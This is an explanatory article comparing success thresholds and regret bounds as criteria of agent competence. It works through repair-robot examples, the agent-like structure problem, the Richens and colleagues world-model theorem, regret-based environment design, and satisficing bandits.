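# Regret Bounds and Success Thresholds as Criteria of Agent Competence

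## What are the two criteria of competence, and what are they for?

A criterion of competence is a rule for judging, from an agent's results, whether it is good at what it does. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a trained neural network, or an animal. Two criteria recur in the theory of agents. A success threshold requires the agent to reach its goals with at least some fixed probability. A regret bound requires it to do nearly as well as a comparator, usually the best that anything could do in the same situation, and the shortfall is called regret. Researchers use both criteria to infer an agent's internal workings from its performance, in particular whether it must have a model of its world.

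*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a maintenance robot that succeeds if it either repairs a broken machine or alerts an engineer. Suppose that on an ordinary day its repairs work half the time, while going to the office finds an engineer 85% of the time. If the robot goes to the office, it passes a test that requires 80% success, and it also does as well as any robot could. At night the office is usually empty and the robot would find an engineer only 10% of the time, so it attempts the repair and succeeds half the time. It now fails the 80% test, although no robot could have done better in its place. Later, during the day, it meets a trivial fault that it could repair 99% of the time, but it goes to look for an engineer instead. Its 85% success rate passes the test, but is 14 percentage points lower than it could have been.

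Whether the robot meets a success threshold depends on the robot and the difficulty of the job. A regret bound removes the effect of the job's difficulty, but somebody has to know the best possible result to apply it.

### The agent-like structure problem

*Behavior versus structure*, an entry in the wiki of the research group Dovetail, distinguishes what a system does from how it does it. Behaviour is the function from observations to actions, and structure is the mechanism that computes this function. Infinitely many mechanisms compute any given function. Quicksort and bubblesort, for example, return the same sorted list by different procedures. The entry explains that structure matters because agent-like behaviour on some inputs does not guarantee the same behaviour on others, whereas a mechanism determines everything the system could do.

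In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists his post as the earliest on the question. John Wentworth included it among the open problems of a wider research programme in 2021. A year later Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who could state and prove a precise theorem before Wentworth did. Kwa wanted the theorem to show that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of their possible states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows or the optimisation behind it gets stronger.

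Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, then spelled out what would count as a solution. The steering must be robust, which Kwa's statement did not say. A search process is a part of the system that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan, and it exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system. A world model is also a separable part, and it takes in observations and answers queries from the search. Wentworth does not accept proofs of behavioural equivalence, which show that a system acts *as if* it had these parts.

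Alex Altair of Dovetail published another version in April 2024, which has three parts. A world model starts with no information about which world the agent is in and updates as observations arrive. A planning module proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. The agent then uses a representation of its values to pick the preferred outcome and takes the action that leads to it.

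Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a pre-formal conjecture because its terms aren't yet defined precisely enough to prove or refute it. If the conjecture is mostly true, an observer could bound how agentic an AI system is from its outward performance, which people already measure during training. If it is false, a system could perform reliably across many environments without having the internal structure of an agent, and Dovetail thinks such systems would be less dangerous.

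Any version of the conjecture needs a premise about performance, and a vague premise can be met by things that have no world model. One reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that a black hole steers far-away matter into a small set of states, yet has no world model. Leaving out performance altogether is also a problem. Theorems in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage start from axioms of rational choice and show that any agent whose choices obey them can be described by a set of beliefs and a utility function. Richens and colleagues observe that one might manage to fit beliefs to a policy that acts purely at random, even though acting at random requires no knowledge of the world. They start instead from success in the actual environment, partly because a tester can measure competence.

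The premise can be stated as a success threshold or a regret bound. Wentworth's wording is closer to a threshold because it describes where the far-away parts end up and makes no comparison with other systems. Richens and colleagues use a regret bound. Altair's sketch starts with a threshold, discarding every policy that scores below a fixed number, and then switches to regret, measuring the shortfall from an ideal score.

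A proof of the conjecture would be a selection theorem, a result of the form "anything that performs this well must have this structure". Wentworth (2021) coined the term in *Selection Theorems* for results about which kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Such a theorem need not mention selection, because if everything that meets the criterion has a certain structure, any process that keeps only what meets the criterion will keep only things with that structure.

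Wentworth sorts such results by three questions: what the agent's high-level components are, how they connect with each other and the environment, and how they relate to the underlying physical system. His standard example is the coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximising expected utility. The components in these theorems are a utility function and a probability distribution. On the third question, the theorems establish only behavioural equivalence, and Wentworth later refused to credit results with this weakness.

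Control theorists have known since the 1970s that an agent *can* act optimally by keeping track of its beliefs about the state of the world. This result is weaker than a selection theorem because, as Nayebi (2026) stresses in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, it left open whether a good agent has to work that way.

### The definitions, with a two-state example

Most of the theorems discussed here place the agent in a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action. The process does not define which states are good, so goals are specified separately. Richens and colleagues add the standard assumptions that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities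 do not change over time, and that there are at least two actions. They also assume that the agent observes the full state. Wentworth had set a stricter requirement in 2022, ruling out any solution whose environment has no hidden state and arguing that the framework must be able to describe the everyday world.

A simplified version of the repair robot example has two states, *broken* and *working*, and two actions, *repair* and *call* (for an engineer). From *broken*, repairing leads to *working* with probability 0.6 and calling with probability 0.9. From *working*, routine repair keeps the machine working with probability 0.8 and calling with probability 0.7.

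A policy, written π, maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action, or to probabilities over its next action if the agent randomises. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal as an input, so the same agent can act differently when its goal changes. Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that a goal-conditioned policy with a fixed goal is an ordinary policy.

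In this literature, a goal is a condition on the course of events. Richens and colleagues build goals from requirements that a state or action occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can require several sub-goals in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has depth 2. An agent can meet an either-or goal in two incompatible ways, such as mending the machine or fetching help, so the agent's first move shows which it judges more likely to succeed.

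The success probability V(π, goal) is the chance that a policy π achieves a given goal in a given environment. It is the sum of the probabilities of every course of events that satisfies the goal. The optimal success probability V* is the highest value any policy can reach on that goal. The two criteria are defined using these quantities.

- Ratio regret bound: V ≥ (1 − δ)V*. With δ = 0.1, the agent must reach at least nine tenths of the best possible success rate. This is the default meaning of "regret bound" from here on.
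- Additive regret bound: V* − V ≤ ε. The agent may fall short of the best by at most a fixed number of percentage points.
- Success threshold: V ≥ θ, with θ fixed in advance.
- Conditional threshold: V ≥ θ, but only on goals where V* ≥ θ. Goals on which no policy could reach θ drop out.

V* is the usual comparator, but an evaluator could also measure the robot against the best policy in a restricted class, such as policies that depend only on the present state.

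Now suppose that when the machine is broken, the robot calls an engineer with probability 2/3 and attempts the repair with probability 1/3. When the machine is working, it always does the routine repair. Its results on three goals, starting from a broken machine and with θ = 0.8, are as follows.

| Goal | V* | V | Additive regret | Ratio regret | Threshold | Conditional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
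| Working eventually | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
| Working at the next step | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 11% | pass | pass |
| Working at both of the next two steps | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 11% | fail | does not apply |

The second row comes from ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.9 = 0.8. For the third, the robot must also survive a further step, which multiplies both V and V* by 0.8. Additive regret shrinks, but ratio regret stays the same because the robot makes the same mistake equally often and the factor of 0.8 cancels out. On a goal where V* is only 0.01, a robot that never succeeds has an additive regret of 0.01, which looks excellent, but a ratio regret of 100%.

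A second robot that always attempts the repair would score 0.6 on the middle goal. Because 0.9 was achievable, its ratio regret is a third, and it fails even the conditional threshold. On the first goal it scores 1, like every other robot, because it can keep trying until it succeeds. Goals of that kind can't be used to distinguish a good robot from a poor one under any of the four criteria.

Nayebi shows that, for a one-step choice between two actions, ratio regret equals the probability of taking the worse action times the gap between the two success rates, divided by the better rate. For the muddled robot that is ⅓ × 0.3 / 0.9, or one ninth. Had the two rates been 0.90 and 0.88, a robot that took the worse action every time would have had a regret of only about 2%. Requiring low regret therefore constrains an agent's choice only when the success rates differ substantially.

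A world model is an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error. In the example, it consists of four numbers, and a robot with the estimates 0.55, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 has a world model with no error greater than 0.05. Richens and colleagues take this definition from reinforcement learning and distinguish it from a looser one that covers any internal representation of the current state, such as the position on a game board. A planner is a process inside the agent that uses a world model to compare the outcomes of candidate actions.

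### Three conclusions a theorem might reach

Three robots choose their actions in different ways. The planning robot uses the four estimates to work out each action's chance of success for whatever goal it has, then takes the better one. The one-rule robot follows one fixed rule: call if broken, repair if working. The look-up robot has a long table that gives the best action for each goal on some list.

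If the goal is to have the machine working, all three robots behave the same way. If the goal is instead to have the machine broken at the next step, perhaps to test the alarm, the planning robot switches to *repair*, which leaves the machine broken with probability 0.4. The one-rule robot still calls an engineer and succeeds with probability 0.1, a regret of 75%. The look-up robot does as well as the planning robot if the goal is on its list.

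At a minimum, a theorem could conclude from good performance that the policy gives some information about the environment. If someone knew nothing about the machine except that "call if broken, repair if working" was the best policy for keeping it working, they could infer two yes-or-no facts, or two bits: calling beats repairing when the machine is broken, and repairing beats calling when it is working. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove the general version in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, where all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. The agent follows a deterministic policy that collects as much reward as possible, and the reward depends on the state and is not the same everywhere. Learning the policy then yields exactly n log m bits.

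Their proof is a counting argument. There are mⁿ such policies, and swapping the transition probabilities of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Finding out which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ, but it doesn't reveal the 0.9 and the 0.6. Recovering numbers like those takes a goal-conditioned policy and many goals. Richens and colleagues prove that a regret bound on enough goals determines every transition probability to within a bounded error.

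If an observer knows that an agent meets a regret bound, the agent's policy shows how its options compare, whereas a success threshold gives a minimum success probability for the option the agent takes. A small environment from Cifuentes shows the difference. It is a row of five positions, where moving past either end returns the agent to the centre. The goal is to reach one of the ends and be back at the centre on the next step. Going left succeeds with probability p_L and going right with probability p_R. An agent that always goes left is within a regret bound of δ as long as p_L is at least (1 − δ)p_R. So an observer who sees it go left, and knows that its regret is at most 10%, learns that p_L is at least nine tenths of p_R. An observer who knows only that the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time learns that p_L is at least 0.8, but learns nothing about p_R.

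A stronger conclusion is that the agent stores the information. In one sense this follows, because the mechanism inside the agent produces the policy, and whatever the policy fixes must therefore have some counterpart in the mechanism. Richens and colleagues make this point about the activations of a neural network. But the counterpart can be very different from a model. The look-up robot's table has entries that read *call* and *repair*, and the number 0.9 is written nowhere in it. An observer could reconstruct a close estimate of that number only by querying the robot on many goals and combining the answers with the knowledge that its regret is low, so the observer does part of the inference. Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that nothing about the form of an internal model can be inferred from their count of bits.

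Nayebi addresses storage more directly by treating whether a model can be recovered from an agent and whether the agent needs a representation as separate questions. He argues that if an agent sees only part of its environment and has low average regret, its memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions. Neither this result nor any other theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

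Richens and colleagues do not claim the strongest conclusion, that the agent uses a stored model to plan. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but leave open whether the agent ever uses one. Neither criterion can settle this, because regret and success thresholds both depend on V, which depends only on the policy and the environment. The planning robot and the look-up robot follow the same policy on every listed goal, so on those goals they pass or fail together under either criterion, whatever the value of δ or θ. Proving that an agent plans requires a further premise about its internals, such as the limit on description length that Altair hopes will exclude giant look-up tables.

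## When does meeting one criterion imply meeting the other?

On any single goal, a success threshold and a regret bound are equivalent tests. If the best possible success probability is 0.9, the threshold θ = 0.8 passes exactly the same policies as the regret bound δ = 1/9, because (1 − 1/9) × 0.9 = 0.8. The two tests differ when a tester applies one value of θ or δ to many goals, because the regret bound then requires a lower success probability on harder goals and the threshold does not.

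### The conversions

An agent that meets a success threshold θ on a goal also meets a regret bound on that goal. V* is a probability, so it is at most 1, and V ≥ θ therefore implies V ≥ θV*, which is the ratio regret bound with δ = 1 − θ. For example, an agent that succeeds at least 80% of the time has a regret of at most 20% in any environment, and the tester doesn't need to know V* to conclude this. A tester who knows V* can tighten the bound to 1 − θ/V*.

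Deriving a success threshold from a regret bound requires a lower bound on V*. Suppose an agent meets a regret bound δ, and V* is at least v on every goal in some set. Then V ≥ (1 − δ)V* ≥ (1 − δ)v, so the agent meets a threshold of (1 − δ)v on that set. The regret bound guarantees a given threshold θ only if V* is at least θ/(1 − δ) on every goal in the set, which is about 0.89 for θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1. If the set includes goals where V* is close to zero, the guaranteed threshold is close to zero.

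An additive regret bound, V* − V ≤ ε, guarantees a success threshold of v − ε on goals where V* ≥ v. This guarantee is trivial when v ≤ ε. A ratio bound of δ always implies an additive bound of δ, since δV* ≤ δ. An additive bound of ε implies only a ratio bound of ε/V*, which is weak on hard goals, where V* is small.

A regret bound nearly implies the conditional threshold, which applies only where V* ≥ θ. With δ = 0.1 and θ = 0.8, an agent can meet the regret bound but fail the conditional threshold only on goals where V* lies between 0.8 and 0.89. For example, if V* = 0.82 and V = 0.75, the agent's regret is under 9%, but it fails the threshold. In the other direction, the conditional threshold limits regret to 1 − θ on the goals it covers and does not constrain the agent on other goals. An agent that met it for every value of θ would be optimal, because setting θ = V* gives V ≥ V*.

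The table applies θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 to five cases.

| Goal and performance | V* | V | Ratio regret | Regret bound | Threshold | Conditional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, done well | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5% | pass | pass | pass |
| Hard, done almost as well as possible | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% | pass | fail | does not apply |
| Easy, done badly | 0.99 | 0.50 | 49% | fail | fail | fail |
| Easy, done adequately | 0.99 | 0.85 | 14% | fail | pass | pass |
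| Impossible | 0 | 0 | undefined | pass | fail | does not apply |

The hard goal passes the regret bound with nothing to spare, since 0.9 × 0.10 is exactly 0.09. The fourth agent passes the threshold and so has a regret of at most 20%, but that is too loose to satisfy δ = 0.1. On the impossible goal the regret bound reads 0 ≥ 0, which is true of every policy, including one that does nothing. The threshold fails every policy there. Neither result tells the tester anything about the agent, but the consequences for a long list of goals are very different: a single impossible goal puts an unconditional threshold on the whole list out of reach, while the regret bound ignores it. (Whether any agent could meet a regret bound on every goal in a rich set is a separate matter.)

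### Raising the bar until nothing passes

Altair ran into this difficulty while trying to turn the agent-like structure problem into a theorem. In his sketch, each policy in a class runs in every environment in another class for t steps and receives one overall score. A filter then keeps the policies that score at least r. He expects the remaining policies to look increasingly like agents as r rises, so a natural theorem would describe what happens as r grows without limit.

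For a fixed t, though, no policy passes the filter once r is high enough. Actions in the sketch are binary, so there are only 2^t action sequences, and Altair reasons that only finitely many scores are possible. Once r exceeds the highest of these, any claim about the policies that pass is vacuous. He therefore replaced r with δ, the difference between a policy's score and the ideal score. A policy with ideal performance passes however small δ becomes.

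For one environment class and one value of t, a success threshold can be restated as a regret bound, because scoring at least r is the same as falling short of the ideal score by at most the ideal score minus r. The choice between the two criteria matters when t or the environment class changes, since the ideal score then changes too.

Altair's limit on description length, meant to exclude giant look-up tables, raised a similar problem. If the limit is too tight, no remaining policy performs well. Altair therefore sets the limit no lower than the length of some policy that is an agent. Without that condition, even a regret bound could leave the set empty, because the policy with the ideal score would be too long to be included. A regret bound also doesn't fix a performance measure that is too easy. Altair mentions that a policy might earn the maximum score by getting its first few actions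 right, in which case zero regret would be little evidence of its structure.

### Choosing environments to train on

Machine-learning researchers faced the same choice in unsupervised environment design, where a program generates the environments, or levels, on which an agent trains. This requires a rule for choosing which levels to generate, and an obvious one is to pick those where the agent scores worst. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tried this rule on mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They had a neural network, called the adversary, place the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point, and rewarded it when the agent did badly. This gives the adversary an incentive to make the goal unreachable, and an agent learns nothing from a maze that nobody can solve.

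Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second learning agent, the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the trained agent's score, an estimate of regret. In an unsolvable maze both agents score zero, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. It is rewarded for mazes that the antagonist can solve but the trained agent can't yet. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on hand-designed mazes they had never seen. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained on worst-score levels and none for agents trained on random layouts. On a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Because regret was measured against another learner, a weak antagonist would make it look smaller than it was.

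Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimizing worst-case regret can guarantee success. Suppose every reward is either a success or a failure, the lowest success exceeds the highest failure by C, and rewards within each class differ by less than C. Suppose too that some policy succeeds on every solvable level, meaning every level where success is possible. This policy's regret is always below C, because the best policy can beat it by less than C on levels where it succeeds, and on levels where it fails, every other policy fails too. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there. So the policy with the smallest worst-case regret must succeed on every solvable level.

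The theorem in effect derives a conditional threshold from an additive regret bound. The problem of the agent with V = 0.75 on a goal with V* = 0.82 does not arise because no reward falls just below the pass mark.

A small example from their appendix shows how a worst-score rule goes wrong. One policy earns 0 on each of two levels. Another earns 100 on the first level and −1 on the second, which no policy can solve. The worst-score rule selects the first policy, because its minimum is 0 rather than −1, although it solves neither level. The first policy's worst regret is 100 and the second's is 1, so minimising worst-case regret selects the second policy, which solves the solvable level.

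Designers rarely know the optimal policy for a level, so they must estimate regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the two most common estimates in simulated robot navigation and found that they correlated more closely with the agent's success rate than with its regret. Training methods that relied on these estimates therefore spent much of their time on levels the agent had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough to compute it. The paper proposes replacing the estimates with the score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. This score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and highest for those it solves half the time.

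This score needs no estimate of V* and still excludes impossible levels, but it also gives zero to possible levels that the agent has not solved yet. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) accept the same limitation in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They propose a better estimate of regret but find that it can overrate unsolvable levels, so they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. Distinguishing impossible levels from those not solved yet would require a reliable comparator, which these methods lack.

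Exact regret has its own weakness, which *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with two T-shaped mazes. The agent cannot tell the mazes apart, and the goal is at a different end in each. Reaching it earns 1 and missing it earns -1, so an agent that guesses averages 0, while a policy given the maze's identity earns 1. The agent cannot reduce this regret of 1. A rule that selects the highest regret will keep selecting these two mazes over ordinary ones, where regret is at most 0.9 but the agent could still improve. The paper's solution is to fix the agent's behaviour on the highest-regret levels, minimise the worst regret on the remaining ones, and repeat.

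Designers still use both kinds of score. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists regret-based and success-based scores as the two common categories. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, includes regret among the ways to generate useful training worlds while avoiding impossible ones.

### When a threshold amounts to optimality

A success threshold is usually more lenient than requiring the best policy, but not always. On the broken machine from the earlier example, calling works at the next step with probability 0.9 and repairing with probability 0.6. If the robot's policy is deterministic, any threshold above 0.6 and no higher than 0.9 passes only the robot that calls. In general, a threshold θ requires the best policy when it is above the success probability of the second-best policy and no higher than that of the best. A regret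 bound δ does the same when it is smaller than the relative gap between those two probabilities, which is one third here.

A randomised policy can have a success probability between those of the two options. A robot that calls with probability q succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.3q, so it meets θ = 0.8 whenever q is at least 2/3. More generally, if the two options succeed with probabilities b and s, with b > s, the agent must choose the better option with probability at least (θ − s)/(b − s) to meet the threshold. This minimum is 1 only when θ = b.

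To place θ in the gap between the best and second-best policies, the tester has to know roughly how often each succeeds, and this differs between goals. If the machine must be working at both of the next two steps, the four possible plans succeed with probabilities 0.72, 0.63, 0.48 and 0.42. None of them meets the threshold of 0.8, which selected the best option on the one-step goal. A threshold of 0.7 would select the best plan on both goals, but a tester could only learn this by solving both. The regret bound δ = 0.1 selects the best plan on both goals without adjustment.

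### What it costs to find an option that is good enough

So far the question has been what a finished policy must achieve. The theory of multi-armed bandits deals with how much an agent must learn to achieve it. In a bandit problem, the agent has several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. It tries one arm at a time and sees a noisy result. Herbert Simon coined "satisficing" in 1956 for settling on an acceptable option rather than searching for the best. A satisficing arm is one whose average reward reaches a threshold.

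If 100 of 1,000 arms clear the threshold, a learner that picks ten at random has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, so it can ignore most of the others. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, prove a general version. If m of n arms are good, the number of samples needed to find one grows in proportion to n/m rather than n, with a further factor for how hard it is to tell good arms from bad.

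The same reduction in samples applies to finding an arm close to the best, since those arms also form a group of some size m. However, certifying that an arm exceeds a known threshold requires samples of that arm alone, whereas certifying that it is within some margin of the best requires sampling every arm at least once, because an untried arm might be far better. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson illustrate this with 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* contest, simulating readers' votes on whether each was funny. A standard algorithm needed several million votes to certify a caption as near-best, even with a very generous margin.

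When a learner must perform well while it learns, its poor choices also count against it. Bandit theorists add up these losses over T rounds. Standard regret is the total shortfall from the best arm, while satisficing regret is the total shortfall below the threshold S, counting only the rounds in which the chosen arm's average reward is lower than S. For a given set of arms, the best algorithms' standard regret grows with the logarithm of T, because the learner never knows for certain that a rarely tried arm isn't better and has to keep checking.

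Satisficing regret can stop growing. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, give an algorithm that runs an ordinary bandit method for a short time, draws one arm at random from those it played, and tests that arm repeatedly. It keeps playing the arm as long as a cautious lower estimate of its average reward stays above S. If the estimate drops below S, the algorithm starts again and runs the bandit method for longer. When the best arm beats S by a margin Δ, the expected satisficing regret is about K/Δ for K arms, apart from logarithmic factors, however long the learner continues. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order K/Δ in general. If no arm reaches S, the algorithm falls back on minimising ordinary regret, with roughly the same guarantee as the bandit method it runs.

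The saving comes partly from leniency and partly from knowing the threshold. When S equals the best arm's average reward, a learner must find the best arm to satisfy it. Even then, Feng and colleagues cite earlier algorithms whose regret stays bounded, because they know the target value and can recognise the best arm when they find it. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gave a logarithmic lower bound on regret for one version of the problem, but *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) contradicted it by showing that regret stays bounded if the learner knows the threshold.

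With resource limits, a learner can have zero standard regret while its satisficing regret keeps growing. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) studies learners that must also stay within a budget. Suppose the budget allows an average reward of at most 0.8 per round, and a learner alternates between a choice that earns 1.0 and one that uses less of the budget and earns 0.6. Its average is 0.8, so its standard regret is zero. But if S = 0.8, it falls short by 0.2 every other round, and its satisficing regret grows each time. The inequalities above convert a regret bound into a threshold for each goal separately, whereas a bound on total regret lets good rounds offset bad ones.

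## How does a regret bound reveal what an agent knows about its environment?

When an agent with low regret picks one option over another, an observer learns that the option it picked was at least nearly as good. This is only a comparison, but a world model consists of numbers. In *General agents need world models*, the conference version of their paper, Richens, Abel and colleagues show how to get numbers from comparisons by offering the agent two bets on the same unknown probability, adjusting the bets step by step, and noting where the agent's choice changes.

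### The theorem

The agent acts in a fully observed controlled Markov process, under the same standard assumptions as before. It follows a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, a restriction that Cifuentes later removed with some loss of precision. For some δ below 1, it meets the regret bound V ≥ (1 − δ)V* on every goal up to depth N.

Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can compute an estimate p̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

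|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer only has to set the agent's goal and see its first action. They can compute the estimate without knowing δ, but they need δ to judge how accurate it is likely to be.

### The probe, step by step

In the repair example, calling an engineer to a working machine keeps it working with probability 0.7, so the machine breaks with probability 0.3. Suppose an observer doesn't know this number. While the machine is broken, they give the robot an either-or goal with two branches, for some whole number k from 0 to 100:

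- Call an engineer now. Then, over 100 trials, have the machine break at most k times.
- Repair the machine now. Then, over 100 trials, have the machine break more than k times.

The robot completes one trial each time it calls an engineer to a working machine. Both branches require the same 100 trials, and the first action only shows which branch the robot has chosen. In general, the first branch starts with action a and the second with some other action b, and a trial consists of taking action a in state s and seeing whether s′ follows.

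Each trial takes two sub-goals, one to reach state s and take action a, and one for the outcome at the next step. The opening action adds one more sub-goal, so a goal with n trials has depth 2n + 1, or 201 for 100 trials.

The robot completes the trials with probability 1, because if the machine is broken, it can keep trying until the machine works again, and each attempt has some chance of success. The robot can't influence how a trial turns out, because the goal fixes the action and the outcome depends only on the state and the action. The probabilities don't change over time, so the trials behave like 100 flips of the same biased coin, and the number of breakages, X, follows a binomial distribution with n = 100 and p = 0.3.

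The best possible success probability is P(X ≤ k) for the first branch and P(X > k) for the second. These add up to 1, so V*, the larger of the two, is at least one half. A deterministic robot has to choose one branch. Starting with any other action would guarantee failure, which the regret bound rules out for any δ below 1.

The observer now varies k. With k = 0, the first branch requires 100 trials without a breakage, which almost never happens, so the robot should repair first. With k = 100, the second branch requires more than 100 breakages in 100 trials, which is impossible, so it must call first. Its choice changes somewhere in between. The estimate of p is k*/n, where k* is the smallest k at which the robot calls first.

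An optimal robot compares the two probabilities exactly. At k = 29 they are 0.46 for "at most 29" and 0.54 for "more than 29", so it repairs first. At k = 30 they are 0.55 and 0.45, so it switches to calling first, and the estimate is 0.30. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median of the binomial distribution, which is never more than 1 away from np, so the estimate is off by at most 1/n.

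### From the switch point to the error bound

A nearly optimal robot may choose the worse of two branches when they are almost equally good. The regret bound limits how much worse the chosen branch can be.

At k*, the robot chose "at most k*". Its success probability V can't exceed P(X ≤ k*), the best that anyone could do on that branch, and the regret bound requires V to be at least 1 − δ times the best on either branch. So

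P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > k*).

Since P(X > k*) is 1 − P(X ≤ k*), this rearranges to

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

One notch earlier, at k* − 1, the robot chose "more than k* − 1", which is the same as "at least k*". The same steps give the mirror image:

P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

With δ = 0, both probabilities must be at least one half, which makes the switching point a median. With δ = 1/2, both must be at least one third. For p = 0.3 and n = 100, the chance of at most 27 breakages is 0.296, which is too small, and the chance of at most 28 is 0.377, so the switch can't come before 28. The chance of at least 32 is 0.367 and the chance of at least 33 is 0.289, so it can't come after 32. A robot with a regret of up to 50% can therefore switch anywhere from 28 to 32, and the observer's estimate of p lies between 0.28 and 0.32.

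To get a formula that covers every p, n and δ, Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It states that a random quantity lands t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), whatever its distribution. Here the mean is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). If k* lies t standard deviations above the mean, then

(1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ P(X ≥ k*) ≤ 1/(1 + t²).

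Turning both ends upside down gives 1 + t² ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − δ), so t is at most 1/√(1 − δ). The same argument works below the mean. Multiplying t by the standard deviation and dividing by n gives

|k*/n − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ),

and replacing n with (N − 1)/2 gives the theorem. The table applies both calculations to p = 0.3 and n = 100.

| δ | Least allowed value of both probabilities | Possible switch points | Largest actual error | Error bound from the formula |
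|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 30 | 0 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 30 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 28 to 32 | 0.02 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 24 to 36 | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 20 to 41 | 0.11 | 0.458 |

The formula is loose because Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution and so does not use the binomial's thin tails. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues derive a sharper rate, whose error is the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n. The table shows why a small δ adds so little error. Near the median, moving k by one changes P(X ≤ k) by about 0.087. A regret of 10% lowers the required probability from 0.5 to 0.474, a drop of less than a third of that change, so the robot cannot move its switch point.

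*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even for agents that usually fail. In the row for δ = 0.9, for example, a robot at k = 30 could succeed as rarely as 5.5% of the time, and its switch point would still give p to within 0.06. This is partly because the observer looks only at the first action. A robot that chooses the right branch and then fails the trials has high regret but still reveals p. At δ = 1, every policy meets the regret bound, so meeting it reveals nothing about p.

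The estimate is exact for transitions that always or never happen. If p = 0, "more than 0 breakages" is impossible, so the robot must choose the first branch at k = 0, which makes the estimate 0.

### What greater depth adds

Suppose a robot is flawless except that it estimates the breakage rate at 0.32. With 100 trials, it switches at 32. Its worst mistake is at k = 31, where it chooses "more than 31", which has a probability of 0.37, over "at most 31", which has a probability of 0.63. Its regret there is 42%, so on these goals the robot still meets a bound of δ = 1/2.

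With 1,000 trials the same robot switches at 320. At k = 319 it bets on at least 320 breakages, which happens only about 9% of the time, so its regret is about 90%. A small error in the robot's estimate that does little harm on short goals can ruin its performance on long ones, so keeping the same regret bound as goals get deeper requires a more accurate estimate. By the formula, with δ = 1/2 and p = 0.3, the observer needs up to 4,200 trials to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, and four times as many to halve that error.

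Richens and colleagues also infer from the theorem that no agent can satisfy a regret bound on long goals in a domain that is too complex, or offers too little data, for anyone to learn accurate transition probabilities. They conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general competence, meaning that any agent trained to handle a wide range of long tasks must acquire, at least implicitly, the information in a world model.

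### How many questions it takes

The theorem assumes low regret on every goal up to depth N, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The proof uses only a tiny fraction of them, one either-or goal for each transition and each value of k. Nayebi puts the total on the order of n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 5 actions and n = 100 trials, that is about 200,000 goals.

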